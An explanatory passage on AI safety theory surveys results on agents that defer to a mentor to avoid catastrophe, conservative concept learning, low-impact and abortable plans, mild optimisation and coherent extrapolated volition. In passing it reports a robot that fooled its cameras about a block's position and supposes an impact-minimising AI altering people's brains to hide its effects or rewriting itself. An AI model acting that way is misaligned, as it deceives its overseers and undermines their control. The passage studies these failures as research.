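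Kosoy's agent can instead delegate a decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser, and it takes an action itself only if the adviser might have taken it under every remaining hypothesis. The adviser therefore only has to show which actions are safe, and the agent works out which of them is best.

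Ignoring constants, an agent that plans over about 10,000 rounds delegates roughly 10 times and falls short of the best possible average reward by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 100 million rounds, it delegates roughly 100 times and falls short by 0.01. The constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, and the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

A real agent rarely meets the same situation twice, so it has to judge which situations are alike. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that what a mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most a constant times the distance between the two. In the paper's model, every round carries some chance of catastrophe. The agent never sees that chance and learns only by asking what the mentor would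 do.

They prove that similarity alone isn't enough to avoid catastrophe. Suppose a million situations fall evenly into 10,000 sections, each with its own right action, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question, and the agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times in them. Even if the similarity assumption keeps the average risk of catastrophe from each wrong guess down to 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is only about 1 in 77,000. A mentor who never errs would avoid it for certain. In general, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations is almost sure to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

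The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, as measured by its VC dimension or Littlestone dimension. The agent follows candidate policies that have predicted the mentor well. Before taking an action, it compares its situation with the earlier ones in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If none is close enough, it asks again. With T rounds and situations described by n numbers, its chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by an amount that shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). If one number describes each situation and there are a million rounds, the excess is 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the agent asks about 100,000 questions. That 1% is the total over the whole run, so the error rate per round falls fast enough to prevent the accumulation in the table.

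*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to worlds in which actions have lasting effects and the agent also has to earn rewards. The agent and the mentor start in the same place and their total rewards are compared, so falling into a trap counts against the agent in every later round. The number of questions and the total shortfall both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million rounds, again without constants, the agent asks in 3% of rounds if one number describes its situation and in 53% if ten do. The share falls to 1% after 10⁸ rounds with one number and 10⁴⁴ with ten.

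Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that these rates barely improve on asking constantly when n is large. They suggest giving the agent initial data so that it doesn't have to learn everything from questions. The agent must also measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody can yet do.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow for far more complicated worlds, including ones whose rules change. Their agent gives a probability to each possible world, takes the most probable ones until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst of them. It tends to hand the decision to its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter don't say how quickly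 this happens, and the calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of worlds.

The four results compare as follows, with n again the number of values that describe a situation:

| | Mentor | World | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | One of a finite list, with finitely many states and actions | Roughly the fourth root of the planning horizon |
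| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Follows a policy from a known, learnable class | Similar situations carry similar risks | Roughly T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Follows a policy from a known, learnable class | Similar situations have similar consequences, which can last | Roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Cohen and Hutter | Follows any policy the agent thinks possible | Any world the agent thinks possible | Probability falls to zero at an unknown rate |

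These theorems are somewhat reassuring when a mentor is available at first and becomes scarce later. They are much less reassuring for a system that has no mentor from the start. The bounds also still allow the number of questions to grow the longer the system plans or runs. Plaut and colleagues leave learning without a mentor to future work. They suggest that an agent might learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as someone who survives serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food.

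The mentor in these models also demonstrates an action instead of approving the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise that a plan leads to disaster even if they would never accidentally cause that disaster themselves. For the folder agent, asking "what would you do with these files?" may therefore be safer than asking "is this script all right?"

### Acting cautiously without an answer

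Cohen and Hutter's agent also has a conservative default, a rule it falls back on when it isn't sure. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause any given event, even if its designers couldn't have described the event. For each event that hasn't happened yet, the agent considers a world exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops once the event happens. Nothing the agent has seen can rule that world out. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep that world in its set, causing the event looks worthless.

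The amount of pessimism this takes can be extreme. The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most:

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here β is the share of belief that the agent's set of worlds covers, w is the prior probability of the real world, and c is the probability of the world where reward stops, divided by w. If c and w are both 1%, the agent needs β = 99.9999% to keep the chance below 1%. With β = 95%, the formula gives an upper bound of 500, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Every action is unprecedented under some description, so any fixed β protects only against events that are fairly simple to describe. When every option looks worthless, the agent is meant to hand the decision to its mentor, which it can't do if the mentor has gone.

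Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a conservative way to learn a concept. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples and 4, 14 and 28 aren't, the simplest rule is "odd numbers", but "odd numbers from 3 to 19" is safer because it covers less. An AI that learned this way from 20 good burritos would make a 21st very much like them, so nobody would need to show it a poisonous burrito first. A conservative planner would also cook the burrito the usual way instead of inventing a new technology.

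The folder agent can apply this to the word "old", which might refer to when someone created a file, last changed it or last opened it. If the user can't say which, the agent can archive only the files that are old in all three senses and list the others for later, though this will leave some clutter behind. Christiano objects in the discussion that conservative systems are at a significant disadvantage compared with bolder ones. That hardly matters for an overnight clean-up, but it would matter more for a sovereign, which has to deal with situations unlike any of its examples.

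Low-impact planning starts from the hope that a large effect is easier to define than a bad one. An AI that avoids all large effects, or checks them with its user, will avoid large bad ones too. But an AI that minimises a badly chosen measure of impact might try to freeze everything in place, alter people's brains so that they don't notice what it did, or cancel out the benefits of the task. And when the AI can't consult its user, it has to give up plans with large effects, including some that the user would have approved.

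Arbital also discusses abortable plans, which an AI can quickly turn into low-impact ones at any point. For the folder, this might mean moving files to a holding area and deleting them only after 30 days, so that a user who returns before then can restore them. This seems the most useful substitute for asking when the user is away briefly, because it keeps the decision open until someone can answer. It doesn't help when the disk is full, since files in a holding area on the same disk still take up space.

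Another idea is mild optimisation, in which an AI told to paint one car pink paints it and stops, instead of searching for ways to make the side effects ever smaller. Telling the AI to accept any good enough result doesn't ensure this, because it might get such a result by rewriting itself to optimise as hard as possible.

Christiano would rather have a system learn most of this caution from people, who would reject plans with huge side effects and so teach the system to avoid them. He argues that hand-written solutions have a poor record in AI compared with learned ones. Yudkowsky worries that nobody will be able to test the learned caution before it matters, because a system might pass on problems like those in its training and fail on new ones. This worry carries more weight when the system will be working alone, since nobody will be there to see it fail. In one case from the discussion,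 a robot that had learned to recognise when a block was in a slot held the block so that it looked right to its cameras, though it was far from the slot. Information about the position of the robot's joints fixed this, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

### Defining the goal indirectly

A designer who can't write down what people want can try to define it indirectly, by describing how to find out. The fixed goal in Christiano's delivery example is defined this way.

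Coherent extrapolated volition is a much more ambitious indirect definition. Under it, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, as far as those wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses it in the exchange with Christiano as an example of what a safe sovereign might follow. It goes beyond the user's own wishes, like the top level of his Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy, and leaves the AI to decide what is good in the long term. Yudkowsky thinks such a system would more likely than not be much harder to build than a low-impact genie.

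In a note on Arbital, Christiano argues that indirect definitions are fairly easy to implement in simple domains, but become more complicated and philosophically much more subtle when a robot can't calculate the full posterior. The designer also has to decide how to combine different people's preferences, and what to do when it is unclear which moral view is right. Two systems with the same definition could therefore pursue different goals if they approximate it differently. A user could catch this by objecting to what one of them did, but a sovereign's designers would have to get the approximation right beforehand.

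An indirect definition also has to include a model of human error, and nobody will be there to correct that model. If the AI stops observing people, what it has learned about them will go out of date.
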